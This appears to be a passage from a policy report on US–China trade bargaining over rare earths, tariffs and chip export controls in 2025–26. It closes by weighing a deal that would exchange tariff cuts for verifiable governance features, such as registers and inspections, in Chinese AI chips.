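China published six announcements on 9 October. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they covered five more rare earths, equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, battery materials, and synthetic diamonds for industrial cutting. The most ambitious, Announcement 61, applied to goods made outside China.

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), would require a foreign company to get a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, and materials for coating chips if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A $500 motor assembly would need a permit if its magnets contained 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold for foreign-made goods with American content is 25 percent. The company would also need a permit if the foreign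 maker had used Chinese technology for processing rare earths or making magnets.

The ministry said it would generally refuse permits for foreign military users, companies on its own control lists, and any subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. The Affiliates Rule uses the same ownership test. The ministry would decide case by case on materials for developing or making advanced chips, for the machines that produce those chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. Advanced chips meant processors made with 14-nanometre or newer technology, which includes all of Nvidia's current AI chips, and memory chips with at least 256 layers. The newsletter Geopolitechs notes that these thresholds are almost identical to those in American controls on China.

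The rule would have affected the factories that make AI processors, although finished processors were not on the list of controlled goods. Chipmakers use metal discs called sputtering targets to lay thin films on silicon, and their machines contain precise motors with rare-earth magnets. A Japanese company sending a terbium target made from Chinese metal to TSMC in Taiwan would have needed a Chinese permit and had to explain what the target was for. China could have learned more about the production of Nvidia's chips and delayed it, much as the United States used its rules on foreign-made goods against Huawei in 2020.

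Pillsbury describes Announcement 61 as China's first attempt to apply its export-control law to foreign-made goods. The rule would have been hard to enforce, because Chinese officials could not easily tell how much Chinese dysprosium was in a motor assembled in Germany. Companies would have had to give each buyer down the supply chain a written declaration of the Chinese content. China could have cut off supplies to a company that lied, but only if it discovered the lie. China suspended the provisions on foreign-made goods on 7 November, before they were due to take effect on 1 December, so they were never tested.

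MOFCOM said the controls were a legitimate refinement of its export system and cited the military uses of rare earths at a time of frequent conflict. Pillsbury suggests the controls may have been a response to the Affiliates Rule. Both explanations could be true. Officials had probably prepared the rules earlier and waited for an occasion to use them, since they are unlikely to have drafted six detailed announcements from scratch in ten days that fell mostly within a national holiday.

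### The 100 percent tariff threat

On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". American share prices fell sharply that day. After negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur two weeks later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the tariff was effectively off the table. The United States formally dropped it after the Busan meeting, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by Vietnam's WTO Center.

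Which threat did more to bring about the deal is unclear. The tariff would have hurt American importers as well as Chinese exporters, and the rare-earth rules would have hurt Chinese mineral companies as well as foreign factories. Each government therefore had some reason to doubt the other would follow through, and both had reasons to settle before the deadlines.

Trump could not make the same tariff threat today, because it relied on emergency powers that the Supreme Court has since ruled do not authorise tariffs. But China's suspended rules can return as soon as the suspension ends. In another crisis the United States would probably rely more on export controls. Scott Kennedy of CSIS says the focus of the dispute has already shifted from tariffs to export controls on both sides (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). A dispute over rare earths would then be more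 likely to involve chips, whether or not anyone had planned to link them.

### What the truce suspended

The Busan deal suspended the newest measures and left most of the older ones in place. The United States also halved its fentanyl tariff.

| Measure | Under the Busan deal | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended to 9 November 2026 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
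| US port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended for one year | Suspension extended |
| 24 points of the US tariff of April 2025 | Suspended to 10 November 2026 | Void since the Supreme Court ruling |
| China's six announcements of 9 October | Suspended to 10 November 2026 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended to 27 November 2026 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
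| China's 24 percent tariff | Suspended for one year | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force | In force |
| China's ban on exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to the US military | In force | In force |
| US controls on advanced AI chips | In force | In force, tightened in November |

The Busan truce removed the danger that China would extend its rare-earth controls to the rest of the world's supply chain, but China kept the April 2025 licensing requirements that had halted American factories.

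The suspensions end on fixed dates. If neither government acts, the Affiliates Rule and the October controls will return in January even if both sides have kept every promise. A snapback, by contrast, rewards compliance because suspended penalties return automatically only if a government breaks a commitment. A fixed end date mainly gives both governments a reason to keep talking and a chance to ask for something new at each renewal.

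### Two accounts of the same deal

The two governments did not publish a joint text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists nine or ten promises by China and four by the United States. MOFCOM's shorter account presents the deal mainly as matching suspensions.

| Subject | White House | Chinese commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
| October rare-earth rules | Suspended worldwide | Suspended for one year, in step with the Affiliates Rule |
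| Older mineral controls | General licences for US users, amounting to "de facto removal" | No mention |
| Soybeans | 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year to 2028 | More farm trade, with no amounts |
| Chinese investigations of US chip companies | Ended | No mention, beyond a reference to individual company cases |
| TikTok and investment | No mention | US commitments on investment; China to resolve TikTok issues |
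| AI chips | No mention | No mention |

The largest difference concerned general licences, which would let an exporter ship to a customer repeatedly without applying each time. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) noted that China's tariff announcement of 5 November confirmed neither the licences nor the soybean purchases. In December the ministry said it had approved some general licences. These made trade easier for the customers concerned, but the controls remained in place because the ministry still decided who received a licence.

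China acted on soybeans, though its published account gave no amounts. In September 2026 Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The United States extended the truce anyway. As with the missing purchases under Phase One, it complained but kept a deal it valued more than the unmet promise.

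One exchange is unusually clear in the Chinese account, which pairs the Affiliates Rule directly with the October controls. Each side suspended a recent measure. The exchange was easy to enforce because each side could see whether the other had complied and could restore its own measure if the other broke the deal. But trading the controls weakened China's claim that they were purely a matter of security. Chip governance features would be less suited to such an exchange because they would arrive much later than a suspension.

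### Blackwell and the H200

Trump said on his way to South Korea that he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi. After the meeting, he said he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell. He added that Nvidia would take the matter up with China, with the US government acting as a kind of referee. The Wall Street Journal reported that several senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had urged him not to offer the chip. In a television interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump said the most advanced chips would be reserved for the United States.

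Less than six weeks after Busan, Trump approved sales of the older H200. He may have raised this with Xi privately, but neither government's account of the deal mentions it. If the approval was part of an unwritten exchange, that exchange would be as hard to enforce as the supposed one over the H20 in July.

### Nexperia and the carmakers

The autumn's most disruptive chip dispute involved Nexperia, a company based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen that makes simple components such as diodes and transistors. These parts often sell for a few cents, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule put Nexperia under US restrictions too on 29 September.

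The next day the Dutch government took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's business decisions, using a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods for the first time. It said it feared the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended the chief executive and gave an independent manager control of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to escape the new restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

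China responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese factories to export. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sent about 70 percent of the resulting chips to China for cutting and packaging, so the ban blocked most of its supply. Honda stopped work at a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen and other European carmakers warned of stoppages. Carmakers could buy similar parts elsewhere, but they needed time to test them for safety.

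The White House announced that China would allow shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants to resume, and in November China began granting exemptions from the ban. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. This settled the dispute between the governments, but the two halves of the company kept fighting over supplies and control. Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory in October. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management.

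An American rule on subsidiaries contributed to a crisis at a Dutch company, and a US–China deal partly resolved it. Hostage risk can therefore spread to companies in third countries whose governments are not part of the negotiations. A deal on chip features would have the same problem if it covered Ascend chips in Malaysia or the Gulf. Local governments could object to the inspections, or make their own demands, after the United States and China had agreed.

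### The 2026 summits and the November renewals

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Beijing summit led to a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng. An agricultural working group under the board was due to first meet soon afterwards. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust.

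Bessent announced the extension of the truce on 23 September, just before the Washington summit. He said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" but did not promise to finish one by January. The extension was for two months, compared with a year for the truce agreed at Busan.

Both governments then extended their suspensions as the deadlines arrived. The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule through BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which did not require public consultation. On 9 November, China extended the pause on its October controls in a short statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended its suspension of port fees and of measures against 27 American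 companies and other organisations, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026).

In its tariff notice that day, the Chinese government said it had noticed American plans to replace the voided emergency tariffs with Section 301 duties and warned that it would adjust its own tariffs if necessary, according to Xinhua's *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施* (2026). The United States proposed such duties two weeks later.

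A new chip rule tested the truce more directly. It restricted renting chips to Chinese companies and required licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. BIS had already filed the rule when Trump arrived in Shenzhen. It took effect on the day he met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury was therefore shaping chip controls while its secretary, Bessent, led the trade talks with China.

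China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but did not target the truce in retaliation. On 23 November it extended its suspension of the near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026). China had reacted much more strongly, or at least more visibly, in the weeks after the Affiliates Rule. The new rule affected fewer Chinese companies, and by November 2026 China had a year of reduced tariffs and a series of summits to protect. The truce was apparently now more likely to survive a dispute over chips, although Chinese officials may have been saving their response for the January negotiations.

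The longer record gives less reason to think a deal would last. In 2025 the two governments agreed on a one-year truce, but in 2026 they could agree on only two months. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts say Trump gained little from the three meetings while Xi improved his international standing. According to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026), the Shenzhen talks that included Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

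### AI as a separate subject

The 2026 talks treated AI as a safety issue. In September, Bessent discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue with China, including a channel for reporting serious incidents. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but did not explain exactly what it is, according to BigGo Finance.

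Nothing made public from these talks makes a tariff or a mineral licence depend on AI safety. The two governments have in effect kept the subjects separate, as Long and colleagues would usually recommend, based on their work on separate agreements. In principle, this protects the dialogue from disputes over soybeans, but it also means that China has no trade benefit to lose if it declines to go beyond talking.

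### How long rare-earth leverage will last

China's leverage depends on how soon other countries can make their own magnets. Mining rare earths is easier than making magnets, and the United States already mines a substantial amount, nearly all at Mountain Pass in California. The mine's owner, MP Materials, stopped sending ore concentrate to China in April 2025 and is refining more of what it mines. It produced 721 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main ingredient of strong magnets, in the third quarter of 2025, compared with about 1,300 tonnes in all of 2024.

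In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of MP Materials shares and guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. An earlier owner of the company's mine went bankrupt in 2015 after Chinese supplies drove prices down, and the guarantee was meant to prevent a repeat. With this support, MP Materials planned a second magnet plant, which would open in 2028 and raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. Vulcan Elements, also American, announced plans in November 2025 for a plant that would make 10,000 tonnes a year. In Europe, Neo Performance Materials opened a factory in Estonia in September 2025 with an initial capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year.

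These numbers are large compared with direct American imports. At the July 2025 rate of 619 tonnes a month, China would send the United States about 7,400 tonnes of magnets a year, which a single company with a capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year could in theory replace. But Americans also import many magnets inside finished motors, electronics and car parts. New factories often take years to reach full output, and customers must test their magnets before using them in cars or aircraft.

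The dysprosium and terbium in heat-resistant magnets will be harder to replace. China refined almost all of the world's supply until the Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium oxide in Malaysia in May 2025 and terbium oxide a month later. Lynas's output is small, and Mountain Pass ore contains little of either element. Manufacturers can redesign their magnets to need less of them, but a car company may have to redesign its motors as well.

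Stockpiles could help sooner. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals for American manufacturers funded by about $12 billion in public loans and private money. A stockpile reduces some of the leverage China gets from slow export licensing, because a factory with six months of magnets can wait through a delay that would shut down one with three weeks' supply. However, China can limit how much its customers stockpile. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against building large stocks.

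China's suspended rules could also affect how long its advantage lasts. They would restrict exports of the equipment and know-how for refining rare earths and making magnets, and stop Chinese experts from helping foreign plants without permission. If the rules return in January, they could delay both Chinese supplies and the projects intended to replace them. They would also give investors another reason to finance those projects.

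Japan's experience suggests that reducing dependence on China will be slow. After China restricted rare-earth supplies to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan financed Lynas, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Over about a decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60 percent. The United States may move faster because it is spending much more and the danger is now more obvious, but China will probably keep strong leverage over ordinary magnets until about 2028 and over heat-resistant ones into the 2030s.

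That period overlaps with the time China would need to design governance features and put them into new chips. As new magnet plants opened, the United States could more credibly threaten to end a broad deal if Ascend chips failed to reply. China therefore has a reason to settle the terms early, while its minerals still give it the most leverage.

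## The argument over bargaining with chip policy

As long as China can halt foreign factories by withholding magnets, American negotiators need something to offer in exchange for them, and China has long asked for relief from export controls. Trump's officials have treated chip rules as part of a wider bargain. Many members of Congress and former officials say the United States should never trade away security controls. Another approach keeps AI safeguards out of trade talks altogether. The Chinese government considers the controls unjust and sees no reason to make concessions to have them removed.

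### Chips as part of the package

The case for including chips is that China is already bargaining with its own most powerful controls. If the United States refuses to discuss chips, it has to answer a threat to its car plants with offers on farm goods and tariffs. Since February 2026, it has also been unable to raise tariffs overnight. According to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, the United States linked export controls to trade talks in 2025 because it depended on Chinese minerals, and Beijing had long wanted that link.

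Lutnick and Bessent defended the H20 decision on these grounds when they called the chip a negotiating item. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made a more general argument, which the lawyer Joe Khawam summarises in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, preserving American leverage, than for controls to push customers towards Huawei and Cambricon. On this view, the United States loses little by selling chips because it can threaten to stop selling them.

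But this makes chips a poor thing to trade, because if selling them helps the United States even when China gives nothing back, Chinese officials have no reason to give anything. Sacks's supporters could reply that the benefit comes later, once Chinese developers depend on American supplies, but China has mostly refused to let them become dependent. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China would import chips to "catch up better".

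Analysts also disagree about which country is in the stronger position. In Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese May Have Gained Export Control Leverage Over US, Expert Says* (2025), the China specialist Derek Scissors said Chinese leverage had ended America's ability to do anything meaningful with export controls. David Feith, a former State Department official, disagreed. He said the United States still freely sells many goods that are crucial to China and could restrict them.

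Feith described a different kind of bargain, in which the United States threatens new controls instead of relaxing existing ones. It did this in May 2025 with design software and ethane, and the talks resumed. But such controls are hard to defend as security measures. Transport Topics observed that none of that spring's restrictions seemed meant to last or to be justified on national security grounds. If officials create controls to trade them away, China has more reason to think the older ones are negotiable too.

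### The case against trading security controls

On 28 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licences, twenty policy specialists wrote to Lutnick asking him to restore the ban. About half were former officials, including Feith and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), they argued that the H20 was better at inference than the H100, which the United States already withheld from China. They expected the Chinese military to use the H20, and said that making it took up factory capacity that American customers needed.

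Their objection to bargaining was more general. They warned that the decision "may embolden China to seek additional access concessions" and prompt similar requests from the 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips. They concluded that the matter was one of national security, not trade.

Members of both parties agreed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had already objected to the sales (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), senators complained that the administration was giving adversaries access to critical technologies "as part of trade discussions" without consulting Congress.

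Later events fit the warning about further concessions. In August 2025 China reportedly asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory, and in December Trump approved the much more powerful H200. However, Khawam notes that China had also lobbied hard for better chips under Biden, so its demands did not begin with the H20 decision. The letter cited H20 orders worth $16 billion from three Chinese companies, but the feared large-scale sales never happened because China discouraged purchases.

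In Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025), a panellist said that European and other governments might abandon plans to reduce their dependence on China if Washington kept using export controls as bargaining chips. The United States needs these allies' cooperation because Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. ASML, the leading Dutch manufacturer, expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal. The Dutch government would find it harder to ask ASML to give up those sales for the sake of security if the United States might trade its own controls for magnets.

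The reported freeze on new export controls in 2025 may be another drawback of bargaining. A technology researcher quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025) saw the same caution about new controls on chipmaking equipment. Other researchers in the report accepted bargaining with chips but said the United States was getting too little in return, for example in its deals with Gulf countries.

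Opponents of bargaining sometimes overstate how new it is. Biden removed a Chinese police laboratory from the Entity List when China agreed to restart cooperation on drug control. Yet CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says that export controls were historically "never treated as bargaining chips" and that governments changed them only in response to new threats, technology or behaviour. In September 2026 the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called Trump the first president to negotiate away export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Removing the laboratory affected very little trade, so Trump's chip decisions are still a large change in scale.

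The main difficulty for this position is that China can apply pressure even if the United States refuses to bargain over chip controls. China began requiring export licences for rare earths in April 2025, before the United States had relaxed any chip control. Opponents of bargaining can reply that the United States has other things to offer, such as tariff cuts. They can also reply that its dependence on Chinese magnets will shrink, though not soon enough to help carmakers that are short of them now.

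An article from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests a compromise in which the US government would state which security controls are not negotiable and assure allies and companies that it will apply them consistently. This would work only if China believed the statement. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks of describing it as necessary for national security, so another statement from the same administration might not persuade anyone. A law would be more convincing because the president could not withdraw it alone.

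### AI safeguards on a separate track

Bessent and Xi have both treated AI risk as a subject for separate talks. The argument for this is that neither country wants terrorists to misuse AI or its own AI systems to escape control. Each government then has reason to cooperate without receiving concessions in return, and a dispute over concessions cannot end the cooperation.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi set a modest precedent by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no trade concession and came four months after China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in a dispute over Taiwan.

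The structure of the 2026 talks also separates AI from ordinary commerce. According to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the New York think tank CFR, the new Board of Trade appears to be for "non-sensitive goods" such as farm products and energy, which leaves out advanced chips, AI and export controls. CFR argues that regular contact can reduce miscalculation, but it calls the trade and investment boards a way to manage the relationship, not a strategic settlement. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* sees the boards as a profound achievement, partly because they may help prevent "surprise attacks" in trade policy.

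The nuclear agreement was easier to reach than a chip agreement would be, because it involved no inspections. Chinese officials can want to prevent AI accidents and still refuse to let American servers query their data centres. Supporters of separate talks would have to show that China also gains from inspections, and the most plausible gain is being allowed to inspect American chips.

Other disputes can disrupt separate talks too. China suspended climate and drug talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Supporters of separate talks can fairly answer that a government may choose to retaliate like this, but a linked agreement could require it to. If a treaty makes chip inspections conditional on soybean purchases, a bad harvest could put the inspections at risk even when both governments want to keep them.

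CFR says rare earths "sit awkwardly" between the ordinary goods and the sensitive ones, and the truce already pairs China's rare-earth rules with the Affiliates Rule. The two governments have therefore been more successful at separating AI safety from trade than at separating export controls from trade.

### Controls as China's grievance

The Chinese government says American controls caused the dispute. Chow reports that in July 2026 Liu Chang, the spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" and respect free trade rules. On this reasoning, lifting a control only restores trade that China should never have lost, so China owes nothing in return.

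The London exchange of June 2025 is the best evidence for this view, because the United States in effect asked China to make concessions to regain access to software and ethane that it had been buying freely in March. If China concedes each time, American officials have a reason to keep inventing restrictions. Americans who oppose trading away export controls likewise argue that giving in to Chinese pressure encourages more of it.

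But China has used the same method. It imposed rare-earth licensing in April 2025 and then counted faster approvals as its contribution to the deal. It also acts as though relief from American controls is valuable, whatever its officials call it. If China expects the controls to stay, it has a reason to concede something to get them removed, even if it thinks they were unjust from the start.

The grievance still affects what Chinese leaders can accept in public. At Busan, each government could say the other had withdrawn an unjustified measure. But under a deal on chip features, Chinese companies would take on a new obligation while the United States would only stop doing something China considers wrong. Chinese officials could defend the exchange more easily if China received something new, such as the right to query American chips.

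### Shared features and one-sided controls

Controls on chip sales benefit the United States by keeping computing power from China, so relaxing them gives China roughly what the United States wanted to deny it. A governance feature instead provides information. If each country can check the other's large computing clusters, both may feel less need to race, and neither loses any of that benefit by sharing it.

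The objection in the July 2025 letter therefore applies only to some deals on chip features. Its signatories opposed giving up controls, so they would have reason to object if the United States offered H200s in exchange for the features. They could consistently accept a tariff cut instead, since that would give China no extra computing power.

The features benefit both countries only if the arrangement is reciprocal, and current American proposals are not. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three chip bills in the defence package, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Such tags would help the United States find its exports but give China no information about data centres in Virginia.

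American companies worry about how even these tags would look to customers. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI, led a group that asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. Roll Call reports that the group wrote that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology was harmful. Huawei would have a similar problem if it tried to sell Ascend chips that responded to American servers.

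Offering compensation for a feature could add to the suspicion. Morrow's work on crises concerned what an offer reveals about a government's resolve, but an offer may also reveal what that government thinks of the feature. Suppose China believes a proposed feature is equally likely to be mutually useful, with a value of 1 to China, or mainly a tool for American intelligence, with a value of −3. China's expected loss is 1, so it would want at least that much in compensation.

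Now suppose China thinks the United States would offer payment for a mutually useful feature 40 percent of the time, and for an intelligence tool 80 percent of the time. After receiving an offer, China lowers its estimate of the probability that the feature is mutually useful from one half to one third. Its expected loss and the payment it needs both rise to about 1.7. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how offering to pay for a feature can raise the payment China needs to accept it.

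Reciprocity could have the opposite effect. If the United States would offer to open its own chips to inspection in 60 percent of the cases where the feature is mutually useful, but in only 20 percent of the others, the offer would raise China's estimate of the chance of mutual benefit to three quarters. China would then expect to break even without any payment. The offer is persuasive because a government that only wanted to spy would find it unattractive.

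A payment need not look suspicious if it matches a real expense. In 1990, rich countries agreed to help developing countries, including China, with the added costs of replacing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though everyone benefited from the replacement. Money to redesign Ascend firmware could be explained the same way. A broad tariff cut would be harder to explain, because its size would be unrelated to the cost of the work.

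### Bills to limit what a president can offer

Congress is close to taking control of some chip sales away from the president. The main bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in the House. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren led a Senate version, introduced on 30 April 2026 according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

| Bill | Main provisions | Status, 5 December 2026 |
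|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licences | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines; gives allies 150 days to align their controls | Same |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Same |
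| GAIN AI Act | Would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones | Passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the previous defence bill |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. By July it was due to be added to the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate Banking chairman gave his approval on 3 December, but Congress still had to vote on a final text. The White House and Nvidia had got the GAIN AI Act removed at a similar stage.

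The bill's review procedure comes from the law on arms sales. In the January version that Khawam analyses, the Commerce Department would notify two committees at least 30 days before approving a licence for a chip such as the H200. Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the older law, and none has stopped a sale.

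The ban on the most advanced chips would constrain the president much more because it has no waiver. It would also cover new chips that companies design to fall just below the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that described the bill as an attack on presidential authority.

In 2025 Trump's advisers reportedly had to urge him not to offer Blackwell chips to Xi. If the law forbade the sale, China would gain nothing by pressing him for it, so a ban could strengthen the president's position in that respect. A ban would also reassure allies that the United States would not suddenly trade away a control it had asked them to copy.

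It would also rule out some useful offers. If China agreed to reciprocal inspections in 2027, the president could not reward it with Blackwell chips, even if most experts thought the exchange worthwhile. Khawam would prefer to apply the review procedure to these chips as well, because a statutory ban can outlast the reasons for it. Concerned about technology reaching China, Congress moved commercial satellites under the stricter rules for arms exports in a 1998 law. It did not let the president move them back until 2013, and it kept the restrictions on China.

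Congressional review could either weaken or strengthen the credibility of a US offer on the H200. China would have to consider that Congress might object. Soviet leaders faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when Kissinger could not deliver the tariff rates he had promised. But an offer that had already passed review might be more believable than a promise from Trump alone, since he banned the H20 and reversed himself within about three months. Khawam points out that presidents usually consult the committees informally before announcing an arms sale. A president who did the same with chips could find out what Congress would accept before making China an offer.

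None of the three bills limits the president's power over tariffs. If they pass, the president would find it easier to promise, in exchange for governance features, a tariff cut than advanced chips. A tariff cut would also avoid the main objection in the 2025 letter. The president would still have to deal with a Congress where members of both parties support chip restrictions. Republicans lost seats in the November midterm elections, as Ng notes, and the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, a week before the truce expires.

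## What a deal on chip features would have to contain

A tariff cut may be the easiest concession for an American president to offer China, but negotiators would also have to decide which chips the deal covers, who checks them, when each side delivers, and what happens if one side stops complying. No published proposal appears to settle these points for a deal that exchanges trade concessions for governance features in Chinese chips. Most writing on US–China trade bargains leaves out these features, and most writing on verifying AI agreements leaves out the trade terms.

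### Proposals so far

In June 2025 the newsletter Interconnected outlined a "tech grand bargain" covering critical materials, chipmaking equipment, AI chips and access to consumer markets, but not chip governance features. It predicted that China would most want relief on chipmaking equipment and would care little for weakened Nvidia chips. After the Geneva truce, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Trump and Xi to move on from tariffs to an AI safety treaty that would govern computing power "on equal terms", but it proposed no trade concessions. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would scrap American chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy on dangerous AI, according to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*.

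The closest published proposal to such a deal is rebuilding.tech's plan for conditional export controls. The Commerce Department would tighten its limits on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse, but not on chips with security features. This would give chip companies a commercial reason to add those features. The plan concerns American exports, but the department could make a similar offer to Huawei through its guidance on Ascend chips.

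Several analysts oppose any such trade with China. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects "chips for safety" deals, in which the United States would relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer recalls that at the first official AI talks, in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the talks to exchanging technical practices and keep export controls out of them. A tariff cut would avoid these objections, but it would not satisfy a columnist in Jewish World Review, who argues that neither tariff truces nor chip access should be traded for promises about AI risk.

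The verification proposals are much more ambitious than a register of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and enforce the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a similar arrangement, Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually contain software that let either country halt them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

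These plans offer no tariff cuts because they assume that both governments will come to fear advanced AI enough to want limits anyway. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a breach but does not give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change. Trade concessions could provide one while the shared fear is still weak.

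### A worked example

In a hypothetical deal, the two governments would exchange tariff cuts for a register of large AI computing clusters. These terms draw on the verification proposals and on what the two governments have already traded.

The deal would cover every Chinese AI accelerator above a set level of performance, so a company could not avoid it by renaming a chip. It would start with exported chips from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. Huawei has offered Egypt about 2,000 AI chips, including 1,408 of its best 950-series models, for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch*. Checking chips in Egypt would reveal nothing about data centres in China, so the Chinese government would have less reason to refuse.

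Inside China, the deal would cover only clusters with the computing power of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find data centres of roughly that size, which draw about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. A lower limit would cover more chips, but China could break it with less risk of discovery.

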